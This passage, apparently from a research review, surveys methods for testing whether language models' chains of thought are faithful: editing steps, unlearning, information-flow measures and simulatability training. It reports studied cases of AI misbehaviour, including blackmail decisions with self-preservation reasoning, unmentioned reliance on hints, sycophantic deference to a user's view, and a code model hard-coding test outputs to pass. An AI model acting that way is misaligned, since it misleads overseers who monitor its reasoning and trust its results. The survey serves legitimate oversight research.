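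Some content also comes back after a researcher removes it. Macar and colleagues resampled from a given sentence and, if similar content reappeared, resampled again from that point. They call the number of rounds before the content disappeared its resilience. Statements about self-preservation usually disappeared within one to four rounds, and removing them hardly affected the decision to blackmail. Planning statements were harder to remove, and removing them had a larger effect. When the researchers resampled only once, all kinds of sentence seemed about equally important. A deletion test can therefore miss an important step because the model writes it again.

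When direct resampling is impractical, researchers can use text that the model wrote under a slightly different prompt. Macar and colleagues gave DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-14B multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a professor's opinion that the answer was B. They chose 40 questions where the hint raised the rate of the hinted, wrong answer by at least 10 percentage points, and for each picked a chain that reached this answer without mentioning the hint. They then moved the opening of the chain to a prompt without the hint and sampled 100 continuations. The longer the opening, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no sudden jump at any one sentence.

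The natural, changed cell requires reasoning that the model wrote itself and that leads to a known wrong answer, and this method could supply it. The method changes many sentences slightly rather than one step, so it is better for testing reliance on a chain than on a particular figure. The researchers selected chains that had already led the model to the wrong answer once, so the resulting rate would overstate how often such chains do so in general.

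### Errors in steps that the answer doesn't need

An error detector should also react to mistakes that don't affect the answer. Suppose the television chain mentions that there are five options, and a researcher changes this to six. The chain now contains an error but still implies 7.2%. A model that reads its steps should keep that answer, while a model that abandons its answer whenever it finds an error should change it. The error might be a reason to distrust the rest of the chain, but checking the multiplication would give 7.2% again.

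This control fails if the edited step does matter. Suppose the step "the other 70% have no television" is changed to "the other 60%". The calculation never uses that figure, but a model could infer from it that 40% own a television and answer 9.6%, which would be a form of reliance. When the solution is a calculation, a program can check that changing the step leaves the final result the same. Other kinds of reasoning require a judgement. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) uses a language model to score how much each sentence supports the chain's verdict, then uses the scores to choose which sentences to edit. Choosing low-scoring sentences would produce this control, though they may still influence the tested model.

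The rate, like CSR's results on irrelevant edits, needs to be compared with that of a similar model trained differently. Only a rate higher than the comparison model's would suggest that the training taught the model to react to errors.

### Irrelevant insertions

LIFT's score combines the effects of removing a step and adding an unrelated sentence. A researcher can separate these effects by inserting the unrelated sentence between two steps without removing any. Suppose replacing the 24% step with a fact about Tokyo changes 60% of answers. If inserting the same fact changes 50%, the unrelated sentence accounts for most of the effect. If inserting it changes only 5%, most of the effect comes from removing the step.

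Subtracting one rate from the other gives only a rough estimate, because the two effects may not be additive. A foreign sentence might do more damage when a step is also missing. Inserting a sentence also lengthens the chain and moves its steps further apart.

*Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026) shows why length needs its own control. Worked examples in a prompt can lower a model's accuracy, and the study tests the hypothesis that they do so by distorting the model's internal representations. After the researchers used random text of matching length to subtract the effect of length, representations shifted more where the examples helped more, which is the opposite of what the hypothesis predicts. The correlation was 0.65 with a p-value of 0.043, so it is not strong evidence for the reversed relationship. But the control takes little extra work, and without it the researchers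 couldn't have separated the effect of the examples from that of a longer prompt.

Controls can also match the source of the inserted text. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) describes harmful and harmless edits to the same number of sentences, plus a control that inserts other human writing wherever the main test inserts machine writing. A similar control for reasoning chains might insert a relevant but redundant sentence from the same source as the irrelevant fact.

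Inserting unrelated statements into a chain of thought can reveal whether a model reacts to odd or off-topic text. A model that only reacts to errors could still pass this test, because a true statement about Tokyo, for example, doesn't contradict anything in the reasoning. Training a model to ignore distractions would also improve its result without making it use the remaining steps.

### Restoring correct steps

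The tests so far damage a correct chain. A control can instead start with a wrong chain and restore the correct step. In the television problem, this would mean replacing 20% with the correct 24% in a chain that leads to 6%. A model that uses its steps should then answer 7.2%. Training that penalises unchanged answers after damage doesn't directly reward this response, so the control comes closer to testing whether the model uses its steps in general.

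But the question also gives 24%, so a model could answer 7.2% from the question alone, perhaps because the repaired chain no longer distracts it. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) avoids this problem in a study of a model that reads an instruction and a camera image, writes a chain of reasoning and then produces actions. The researchers changed the instruction to name the wrong object, which led the model to name the wrong object in its reasoning too. They then replaced that reasoning with a chain the model had written from the correct instruction and the same image.

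The correct instruction could now affect the actions only through the chain. When the chain was replaced, the actions moved back towards the intended object. This is good evidence that they depended on the chain's content, because replacing a chain that only restated what the image already determined should have made no difference. The model had also written the replacement text itself, though under a different instruction.

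The same approach works for text. A researcher could change the question to say 20% and supply a chain that the model wrote when the question said 24%. A model working from the question would answer 6%, so one that answers 7.2% must have taken the figure from the chain. As with other tests of reliance, this result would show only that the chain can override the question, not that the model normally uses the chain.

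### Withholding kinds of edit

Testing a model on kinds of edits it did not see in training can rule out the possibility that it learned a rule that fits only the training edits. CSR did well on such a test, but error detection could still explain the result.

A withheld edit is informative only if it lacks the feature the model might have learned. If the model might have learned to detect errors, the withheld edits should include errors in steps the answer doesn't need, and correct steps that change a wrong answer. If it might have learned to recognise an editor's style, the withheld edits should come from another editor. When one language model writes all the edits, every kind may share its phrasing, and the tested model can recognise that phrasing in edits it has never seen. *perturber* supports using a wide range of edits, since harmless edits of visibly different kinds all changed some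 answers.

Developers could also be tempted to train on the full two-by-two design once it becomes a standard test. This would be better than training on one cell, because odd wording would no longer earn a reward by itself. But the rates would then become less reliable measures, as any measure does when it is used as a target. Developers therefore have to keep some edits out of training, and they shouldn't repeatedly use results on those edits to choose between models either.

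### Checking that the edits worked

All of these comparisons assume that edits meant to change the content did so. Let v be the share of such edits that really change the implied answer, a the rate of changed answers after them, and b the rate after the ones that turn out to be harmless. The measured rate is

va + (1 − v)b.

If 70% of edits are effective, a model that changes its answer after 95% of the effective edits and 5% of the harmless ones has a measured rate of 68%. A model that changes its answer after only 70% of effective edits would score almost the same, 67%, if 95% of the edits were effective. The first model responds to effective edits far more often, but the larger share of harmless edits in its test hides the difference. The informal check by Radhakrishnan and colleagues suggests this is a realistic concern.

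Simple filters remove edits that obviously failed. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* discards a sample if the editing model returned a sentence unchanged or nearly so, cut the text short, or received a text that lacked what the edit needed, such as a cause and an effect to reverse. In *Critical or Compliant?*, two people independently reviewed 120 edited chains, 40 for each of three kinds of error. This is enough to estimate roughly how many edits failed, but not to identify the failures among the unreviewed chains.

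Formal proof checking can miss a false reasoning step if the error is corrected in translation. Software can translate a mathematical step into the language of a proof assistant such as Lean, which then verifies any proof of the statement or of its negation. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) tested eight such translators on 12,784 reasoning steps and on edited versions meant to make correct steps false. Translators built specially for the task often turned a false step into a provable statement, which the researchers call silent correction. General-purpose models did this much less often.

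In one example, an edit changed 45 to 51 in a problem where 3ˣ = 5. The translator declared x to be a natural number, although it had correctly used a real number for the unedited version. No natural number satisfies 3ˣ = 5, so any conclusion follows from the premise and the false step became provable. A researcher who relied on this translator would have wrongly concluded that the edit hadn't introduced an error. Among the specialised translators, those that were better at translating correct steps were also more likely to silently correct false ones, so good performance on ordinary mathematics doesn't guarantee a good check on edits. A failed search for a proof doesn't show that a statement is false, because it may just be hard to prove.

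A check for reliance should recalculate the answer implied by the edited chain, which a short program can do for arithmetic. Confirming that the edited step is false is not enough, because the statement that there are six options, for example, is false but leaves the answer at 7.2%. The check should also be independent of the tested model, because discarding every edit that fails to change the model's answer guarantees a high score.

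### Testing the measures on known cases

Researchers can test a measure by applying it to models whose behaviour they already know. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (Zaman and Srivastava, 2025) created such cases by giving models false beliefs. One version of a model learns that Rihanna is a researcher, and another learns that she is a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer, but for different reasons. The explanation that she is a researcher is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

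Their score, which they call diagnosticity, is the share of pairs in which a measure ranks the faithful explanation above the unfaithful one. If F is the measure, u a faithful explanation and v an unfaithful one, the score over a set of pairs Z is

D(F) = (1/|Z|) Σ 1[F(u) > F(v)],

where the bracket counts as 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. Guessing should give about 0.5. Zaman and Srivastava tested Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B on fact-checking, analogies, counting objects and questions that combine several facts. The last column of the table is the plain average of the eight published scores, four for each model.

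| Measure | Fact-checking, Qwen | Fact-checking, Gemma | Average over both models and all tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early answering | 0.75 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
| Filler tokens | 0.82 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.49 | 0.41 | 0.51 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.55 |

Paraphrasing did best, beating chance by a statistically significant margin in five of the eight cases, but no measure did so in all eight. In fact-checking, early answering and filler tokens gave opposite results for the two models. For early answering, Zaman and Srivastava suggest that cutting an explanation short can turn it into nonsense, so a fall in the answer's probability may partly reflect the model's reaction to unfamiliar text.

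The known cases are not entirely certain, though. In the main experiments, the prompt supplied the false beliefs, and a model may not fully adopt them. To check this, the researchers compared the probabilities each model assigned to the two explanations, expecting the faithful one to be more probable. It nearly always was in fact-checking, but less than half the time in the analogy task, perhaps because the new beliefs conflicted with well-known facts about capital cities. Results from the analogy task are therefore poor evidence about the measures. The researchers also wrote most explanations from the edited facts instead of having the model write them, which brings back the problem of foreign text.

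The score also penalizes measures that only record whether an answer changed, because a pair counts as a failure if the faithful and unfaithful explanations both score 0. The yes-or-no version of early answering got 0.03 on fact-checking for Qwen, compared with 0.75 for the version that uses changes in probability. Many ties would explain such a low figure, so 0.5 is not a fair baseline for such measures.

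These pairs test whether a measure prefers the right explanation for a given model. They don't include a model that reacts to edits without following them, which is the case that matters most here. Small models trained on arithmetic can supply one. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, trained three-layer transformers from scratch on chains such as

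2 × 9 − 19 → 18 − 19 → 96.

All arithmetic is modulo 97, meaning that results wrap around after 96, so −1 becomes 96. The researchers added random errors to the question or the middle step in some training examples. By varying how often each error occurred and how long they trained, they obtained three kinds of behaviour:

- In stepwise reasoning, the answer depends only on the middle step.
- In skip-step reasoning, the answer depends only on the question.
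- In mixed reasoning, the model answers confidently if the question and the step agree. If they conflict, it gives all 97 numbers almost equal probability.

If the middle step becomes 30 − 19, it implies 11. The next table shows how an ideal model of each kind would respond to random changes in the first number of that step.

| Behaviour | Answer after changing 18 to 30 | Answers changed by random edits (%) | Implied-answer rate (%) |
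|---|---|---|---|
| Stepwise | 11 | About 99 | 100 |
| Skip-step | 96 | 0 | About 1 |
| Mixed | Any number | About 99 | About 1 |

The stepwise figure is just under 100% because a random replacement is occasionally the original number. A test that counts changed answers separates skip-step reasoning from the other two but gives stepwise and mixed reasoning the same score. The implied-answer rate separates stepwise from mixed reasoning almost perfectly. Under a penalty like CSR's, mixed reasoning would also have a divergence of ln 97, or about 4.57 nats, even though the model has not used the altered number to find a new answer.

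This comes close to demonstrating sensitivity without reliance. It shows that a network can learn to detect a conflict and become uncertain without following the altered step. But the behaviour emerged from ordinary next-word training on noisy examples, with no reward for changing answers, so it doesn't show that training on perturbation tests produces the same behaviour in a language model. When the question and the step contained errors equally often, the model was still in the mixed state at the end of training. When the question contained errors less often than the step, the model passed through stepwise and mixed reasoning before settling on skip-step reasoning.

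Wang and colleagues' models have a vocabulary of only numbers and a few symbols, so they can't be used to test for reactions to odd wording. A researcher could add a second, rarely used symbol for each number. Replacing 18 with its rare symbol would then change how a step looks but not what it means, which would allow the full two-by-two design.

### Building one model of each kind

The obvious next experiment is to train language models to have each behaviour on purpose. Starting from copies of one model, researchers could train one copy to give the implied answer after every changed step. They could train another to change its answer after odd wording, whatever the step says, and a third to choose an answer other than the original and the implied one whenever the chain contains an error. All three should answer correctly from unedited chains, so that differences in accuracy don't reveal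 which is which. The controls should then produce the following results:

| Test | Reads its steps | Reacts to odd text | Reacts to errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Odd wording, same content | Keeps its answer | Changes it | Keeps it |
| Needed step changed, natural wording | Gives the implied answer | Keeps it | Gives another answer |
| Error in an unneeded step, natural wording | Keeps it | Keeps it | Changes it |
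| True but irrelevant insertion | Keeps it | Changes it | Keeps it |
| Question says 20%, chain says 24% | 7.2% | 6% | Neither |

A fourth copy, trained to answer from the question alone, would keep its answer in the first four tests and give 6% in the last. Researchers who score the models should not know which copy is which, and the test edits should differ from those used to train the copies. Otherwise the measure might succeed only because it detects the exact reaction that the researchers trained into the copies.

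Real training is unlikely to produce such pure types. A model might follow its steps on easy questions but abandon its answer after errors on hard ones. Researchers could imitate this mixture by rewarding the implied answer in, say, a quarter, a half or three quarters of the training examples, then check whether the measured rate rises with that share. Deliberately trained reactions may also be cruder than those that arise as a side effect of another objective, so a measure could tell the deliberately trained models apart and still miss a subtler version of the same behavior.

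## Measures that leave the reasoning text unedited

Researchers can also test a chain of thought without changing its text. They can alter the model's weights, measure how information moves inside the model, or change the question and check whether the chain predicts the new answer. These tests introduce no odd text, so a model can't score well merely by reacting to it, but it may score well for other reasons.

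### Removing a step's knowledge from the weights

A model can often reconstruct a deleted step from what it already knows. Tutek, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Faithfulness of Chains of Thought by Unlearning Reasoning Steps*, therefore tried to remove the knowledge itself. They used unlearning, which is fine-tuning that makes a chosen text less probable:

1. The model answers a question directly, and again after writing a chain. The researchers keep the question only if the two answers agree.
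2. They split the chain into sentences and treat each as a step.
3. They train a copy of the model to give the content words of one step a lower probability. A penalty keeps the copy's predictions on steps from other questions close to the original model's.
4. The copy answers the question directly, without a chain.
5. They repeat this for every step. The chain counts as faithful if unlearning any step changes the answer.

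The training changes only one matrix in each layer, where earlier research had located stored facts. Tutek and colleagues also tested whether it harmed the model more widely. Accuracy on MMLU barely changed, and 95% to 99.5% of answers to 20 other questions from the same set stayed the same.

An earlier version of *Measuring Chain of Thought Faithfulness by Unlearning Reasoning Steps* tested four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters on four sets of multiple-choice questions. Unlearning changed the answer for between 22% and 71% of questions, depending on the model and question set. In 12 of the 16 combinations, unlearning changed the answer more often than inserting a mistake into the chain did. For Llama-3-8B on OpenBookQA, unlearning changed 44% of answers and mistakes changed 18%. The largest exception was Phi-3 on StrategyQA, where unlearning changed 22% and mistakes changed 50%. Unlearning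 had also worked least well there, lowering the probability of the steps by only 19%, so the low score may reflect a weak intervention. The version published later that year added a fifth question set.

The altered copy receives only the question, not the chain, so a reaction to odd text cannot directly raise this score. For the same reason, the test measures whether the chain describes knowledge that the model uses when it answers directly, rather than whether the model relies on the chain. Tutek and colleagues keep only questions where the direct answer matches the answer after a chain, and *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) applies the measure with the same restriction. This excludes every question where writing a chain changed the answer, and those are the questions where the model is most likely to have needed its steps.

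### Side effects of unlearning

An answer may also change because unlearning has disturbed the model in general. Mitsuhashi, Morio and colleagues (2026) tested this with two controls in a student workshop paper, *Disentangling the Effects of Unlearning in Measuring Parametric Faithfulness of Chain-of-Thought*. In one control, the model unlearned an irrelevant step of similar length from another chain. In the other, it unlearned the real step with its words shuffled. The table gives the percentage of questions on which Llama-3-8B changed its answer.

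| Question set | Real step (%) | Irrelevant step (%) | Shuffled step (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge (science) | 40.6 | 22.3 | 27.4 |
| OpenBookQA | 43.1 | 23.9 | 28.9 |
| Sports | 26.9 | 17.0 | 19.3 |
| StrategyQA | 34.4 | 25.3 | 23.1 |
| Average | 36.3 | 22.1 | 24.7 |

On a question about which object refracts light, the model chose eyeglasses. Its answer changed after it unlearned the step stating that eyeglasses are a great example. It also changed after it unlearned a sentence about something taking decades to decompose. Even the first change is ambiguous, because that step states the answer, so unlearning it trains the model against the word "eyeglasses".

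These control rates are surprisingly high for an intervention that seemed so precise, probably in part because each chain has several chances to pass. If unlearning one irrelevant step changed 5% of answers, and the steps acted independently, a chain of five steps would have a 23% chance of passing by accident (1 − 0.95⁵), and a chain of ten steps would have a 40% chance. Mitsuhashi and colleagues found that scores rose with the number of steps for both real and control steps, as expected if each step is another chance to pass.

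They subtract the control rate from the original rate, which for the irrelevant-step control gives 36.3 − 22.1 = 14.2 points. If accidental and genuine changes are independent, some questions would have changed for both reasons, and the genuine rate would be (36.3 − 22.1)/(100 − 22.1), or about 18%. Tutek and colleagues read their score as a lower bound on faithfulness, assuming that the changes came from removing the intended knowledge, and either figure undermines that reading. Tutek and colleagues also found a correlation of 0.935 between how thoroughly unlearning worked and how often answers changed. They took this as evidence that the chains were generally faithful, but stronger unlearning could also cause more accidental changes.

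The controls are also imperfect, because a model may recover the original meaning of a shuffled sentence, and some irrelevant sentences may disturb the weights more than the real step does. The difference between real and control steps was much smaller for a 70-billion-parameter model. Mitsuhashi and colleagues suggest that large models have more alternative ways to reach an answer, but they didn't test this, and they reused the learning rates chosen for the 8-billion-parameter model.

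Unlearning suits factual questions better than arithmetic, as Tutek and colleagues acknowledge. A fact such as the range of an albatross can be fairly separate from the rest of a model's knowledge, but the model uses its ability to multiply 0.24 by 0.3 in many other problems, so removing that ability would harm its performance on them too. The 24% in the television problem is harder still to unlearn because it comes from the question. The weights contain no fact to remove, and the altered copy can read the figure again.

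### Three properties of information flow

Another approach leaves the weights and the text unchanged and measures which parts of the text the answer depends on. Finding information inside a model doesn't show that the answer depends on it. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a simple classifier could read the nesting depth of brackets from Gemma's internal values with 82% accuracy, yet Gemma solved none of the bracket problems.

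Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, ask whether the information that determines an answer passes through the chain or goes straight from the prompt to the answer. With P for the prompt, C for the chain and A for the answer, they require three properties:

- Sufficiency: the chain determines the answer. The entropy H(A | C), which is the uncertainty about the answer given the chain, is low.
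- Completeness: once the chain is known, the prompt says almost nothing more about the answer. The conditional mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to zero.
- Necessity: perturbing the chain changes the answer.

In the television problem, a chain that states both percentages and multiplies them is sufficient and complete. If a professor's opinion in the prompt had changed the answer and the chain didn't mention it, the chain would be incomplete. Necessity is the same as sensitivity, because any change in the answer satisfies it. Even together, sufficiency, completeness and necessity don't establish reliance on reasoning steps, because a chain consisting only of "The answer is 7.2%" would have all three if the model copied its answer from that sentence.

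### Masks and gradients

Jia and colleagues measure sufficiency by giving the chain to a separate model and calculating the entropy of its answer. They measure the other two properties with masks and gradients.

A mask prevents the positions where the model writes its answer from attending to part of the text. Blocking the prompt gives answer probabilities written as p(A | C), and blocking the chain gives p(A | P). The researchers then calculate:

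- KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | C)), the direct effect of the prompt, which should be low for a complete chain;
- KL(p(A | P, C) ‖ p(A | P)), the effect of losing the chain, which should be high for a necessary one.

The gradient measures need no mask. Let gₜ be the size of the gradient of the answer's loss with respect to the vector that represents token t in the model. It indicates how strongly the loss would respond to a very small change in that vector. The prompt's share of the total gₜ measures the prompt's direct effect, and the chain's share measures necessity.

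To validate the measures, Jia and colleagues gave two models GPQA questions with hints and kept the cases where the hint changed the answer. Four language models judged whether each chain acknowledged the hint's influence. Qwen3-8B acknowledged it in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. Qwen also scored as more faithful on the entropy and gradient measures. The masking measure of necessity wrongly ranked the DeepSeek model higher, by a statistically significant margin.

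This is good evidence against the masking measure of necessity, but much weaker evidence for the others. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have an even chance of ranking them correctly. The standard used to judge the measures is also disputed, since *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* argues that a chain can be faithful without mentioning a hint.

Jia and colleagues attribute the reversed ranking to an unidentified bias. One possible cause is that masking is itself off-distribution. The model learned to answer with access to everything before the answer, so a mask puts it in a state that did not occur in training, even though the text still looks normal. A large shift may therefore reflect disruption from the mask, whether or not the model was using the chain's content.

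KL divergence has another weakness, which CSR's penalty shares. It keeps growing as the probability of the original answer falls, even when that probability is already close to zero. Jia and colleagues found a related problem in a model that had become almost certain of its answers. The direct effect they measured rose and fell with the model's remaining uncertainty.

Masking the prompt doesn't isolate the words of the chain. The chain's positions can still attend to the prompt, so their internal values may contain a hint that the words never mention. A chain could then score as complete even though a reader would learn nothing about the hint from it.

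Gradients avoid the disruption of editing because they come from an ordinary run, but they describe only very small changes. Replacing 24% with 20% is a large jump between two vectors, and the gradient at 24% may not predict its effect well. A model that reacts only to plainly odd text might not score higher on this measure, since the chain is intact. But gradients provide no implied answer to compare with the model's answer, so a model that reads its steps closely only to check for errors could score as high as one that reasons from them.

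The shares also depend on the chain's length. If 100 prompt tokens and 300 chain tokens all have equal gradients, the chain's share is 75%, leaving aside the answer's own tokens. Doubling the chain's length raises its share to 86%, although no token matters more than before. Comparisons between models that write chains of different lengths should allow for this effect.

### Training that changes the update

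Jia and colleagues also tried to make models pass more information through their chains. They used reinforcement learning that rewards correct answers or working code, and left the sampled chains and the rewards unchanged. Their methods alter only how the model learns from those samples:

- The update mask stops the answer from attending to the prompt while the training loss is calculated.
- The gradient mask leaves that calculation alone, but stops training from reinforcing the answer's direct attention to the prompt.
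- The CoT gradient lets only the chain's positions contribute directly to changes in the weights.
- FACT disturbs the model's internal representation of the prompt in a direction chosen to increase the loss, and trains the model to cope with it.

None of these methods rewards a changed answer or shows the model a damaged chain, so they have no obvious way to train the reaction that CSR's penalty might encourage.

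In an arithmetic task, each problem came with a professor's guess, which was correct 75% of the time. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning increasingly followed wrong guesses but seldom mentioned them. All four methods made it mention the guess much more often. The CoT gradient also substantially improved accuracy when the guess was wrong, so it seems to have made the model depend less on the guess.

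In a code-repair task, the model could see the tests and could cheat by writing a table of the expected outputs instead of fixing the program. Under every method, a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model learned to pass nearly all the visible tests but only about 32% of the hidden ones. The table almost never appeared in the chain with ordinary training or the gradient mask, but it appeared far more often with the other three methods. A 12-billion-parameter model behaved similarly. The gradient mask had worked in arithmetic, so its failure here suggests that these gains depend on the task.

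In the most useful test of generalisation, Jia and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics without hints, then added wrong hints to 1,000 new problems. After CoT-gradient training, the model followed the hints about as often as after ordinary training, and it was about as accurate without them. But when it followed a hint, its chain contained the hinted value in around 90% of cases, while that rate fell during ordinary training. They didn't try either mask because masking takes too much computation on long texts.

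The gradient scores also improved, but this is weaker evidence than the changes in what the chains reveal, because several of the methods work directly on the routes that those scores measure. Even so, the models may have learned to draft the answer in the chain and then copy it. In a published code example, the trained models' chains discuss edge cases and then contain the entire table, which the final answer repeats. Anyone monitoring the model would want to see that table, but it doesn't show that the model reached its answer through the reasoning that precedes the table.

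### Reasoning that predicts behaviour

A faithful chain should also help a reader predict what the model would do in a slightly different situation, a property called simulatability. Hase and Potts (2026) train models for this property in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*.

In their main experiments, the model answers a two-option question that contains a cue, such as a user's opinion, and then answers the same question without the cue. A second model, the simulator, reads the original question, the chain and the answer, and predicts the model's answer to the version without the cue. Training rewards chains that lead to correct predictions and penalises those that don't. If a chain fails, a copy of the model makes up to ten attempts to rewrite it so that it states the cue's influence.

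In one example, a user asked whether it was wrong to eat a husband's last doughnut after he had said he was saving it, and added that they thought the answer was no. Before training, the model reasoned in its chain of thought that the act was minor and answered no. After training, it reasoned that the act was inconsiderate and the answer should be yes. It then stated that it would adjust to the user's view and answered no. The simulator could now predict that the model would answer yes if the user had not given an opinion.

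Hase and Potts report a 35-point gain in monitor accuracy for gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, on MMLU questions with cues. The measure is actually the G-mean,

√(recall × (1 − false-positive rate)),

where recall is the share of influenced answers that the simulator detects. They chose it because plain accuracy can mislead here. The training cues changed about 35% of the model's answers, so a simulator that never predicted any influence would be right about 65% of the time, but its G-mean would be zero.

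On four other question sets, the G-mean rose by 31 to 48 points. On one of them, SNLI, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, recall rose from 12% to 87% with a false-positive rate below 3%. These figures imply a G-mean gain of at least 57 points, which exceeds the reported maximum of 48, so they may come from a different run or contain an error. The improvement is large either way. It also carried over to new cues, and a smaller version of the model improved by 28 to 47 points on question sets it hadn't trained on. Just describing the test in the prompt improved Qwen3-235B by 11 points, compared with 36 from training, so some of the ability was already present.

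The gains were far smaller when a language model altered the questions more freely, for example by asking about the opposite case. Simulator accuracy rose by about 2 points. On two of the four question sets, a simulator that saw only the model's answer also improved. The model's answers on those sets had become easier to predict without the chain becoming more informative. Accuracy didn't improve on MMLU.

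Training also largely failed with dissuading cues, which count against an option (for example, a comment in the prompt that marks it as incorrect). The G-mean for Qwen3-235B rose only from 53% to 57%, compared with 34% to 72% for persuading cues. The model had trained on these same dissuading cues and fitted the training examples perfectly, but it didn't apply what it had learned to new questions. Hase and Potts suggest that language models handle negation poorly.

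A model can't raise its simulatability score by reacting to odd text, but simulatability becomes a proxy for faithfulness once a model trains on it. The model then needs to write whatever helps the simulator, and ending the chain with a short admission that it used a cue may be enough, whether or not the preceding steps produced the answer. If the model added this admission whenever it saw a cue, the false-positive rate would be high, so the low rate on SNLI is evidence against that crude shortcut.

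Another experiment shows more clearly that the model was writing to do well on the test. The researchers put the cue only in the altered question, so the model had to explain in advance how it would respond to a cue it hadn't seen. It learned to guess the kind of cue, describing its response to one kind when the altered question might contain another.

The reward can also change the behaviour that the chain is supposed to describe. Hase and Potts give extra weight to chains that correct a prediction the simulator would otherwise get wrong, and these are mostly cases where a cue changed the answer. Training on them therefore teaches the model to follow cues as well as to report their influence. A weight of 5 kept the rate of influence roughly constant in large models, but higher weights could increase it. A model would be perfectly predictable if it always stated the answer it would otherwise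 have given and then deferred to the cue.
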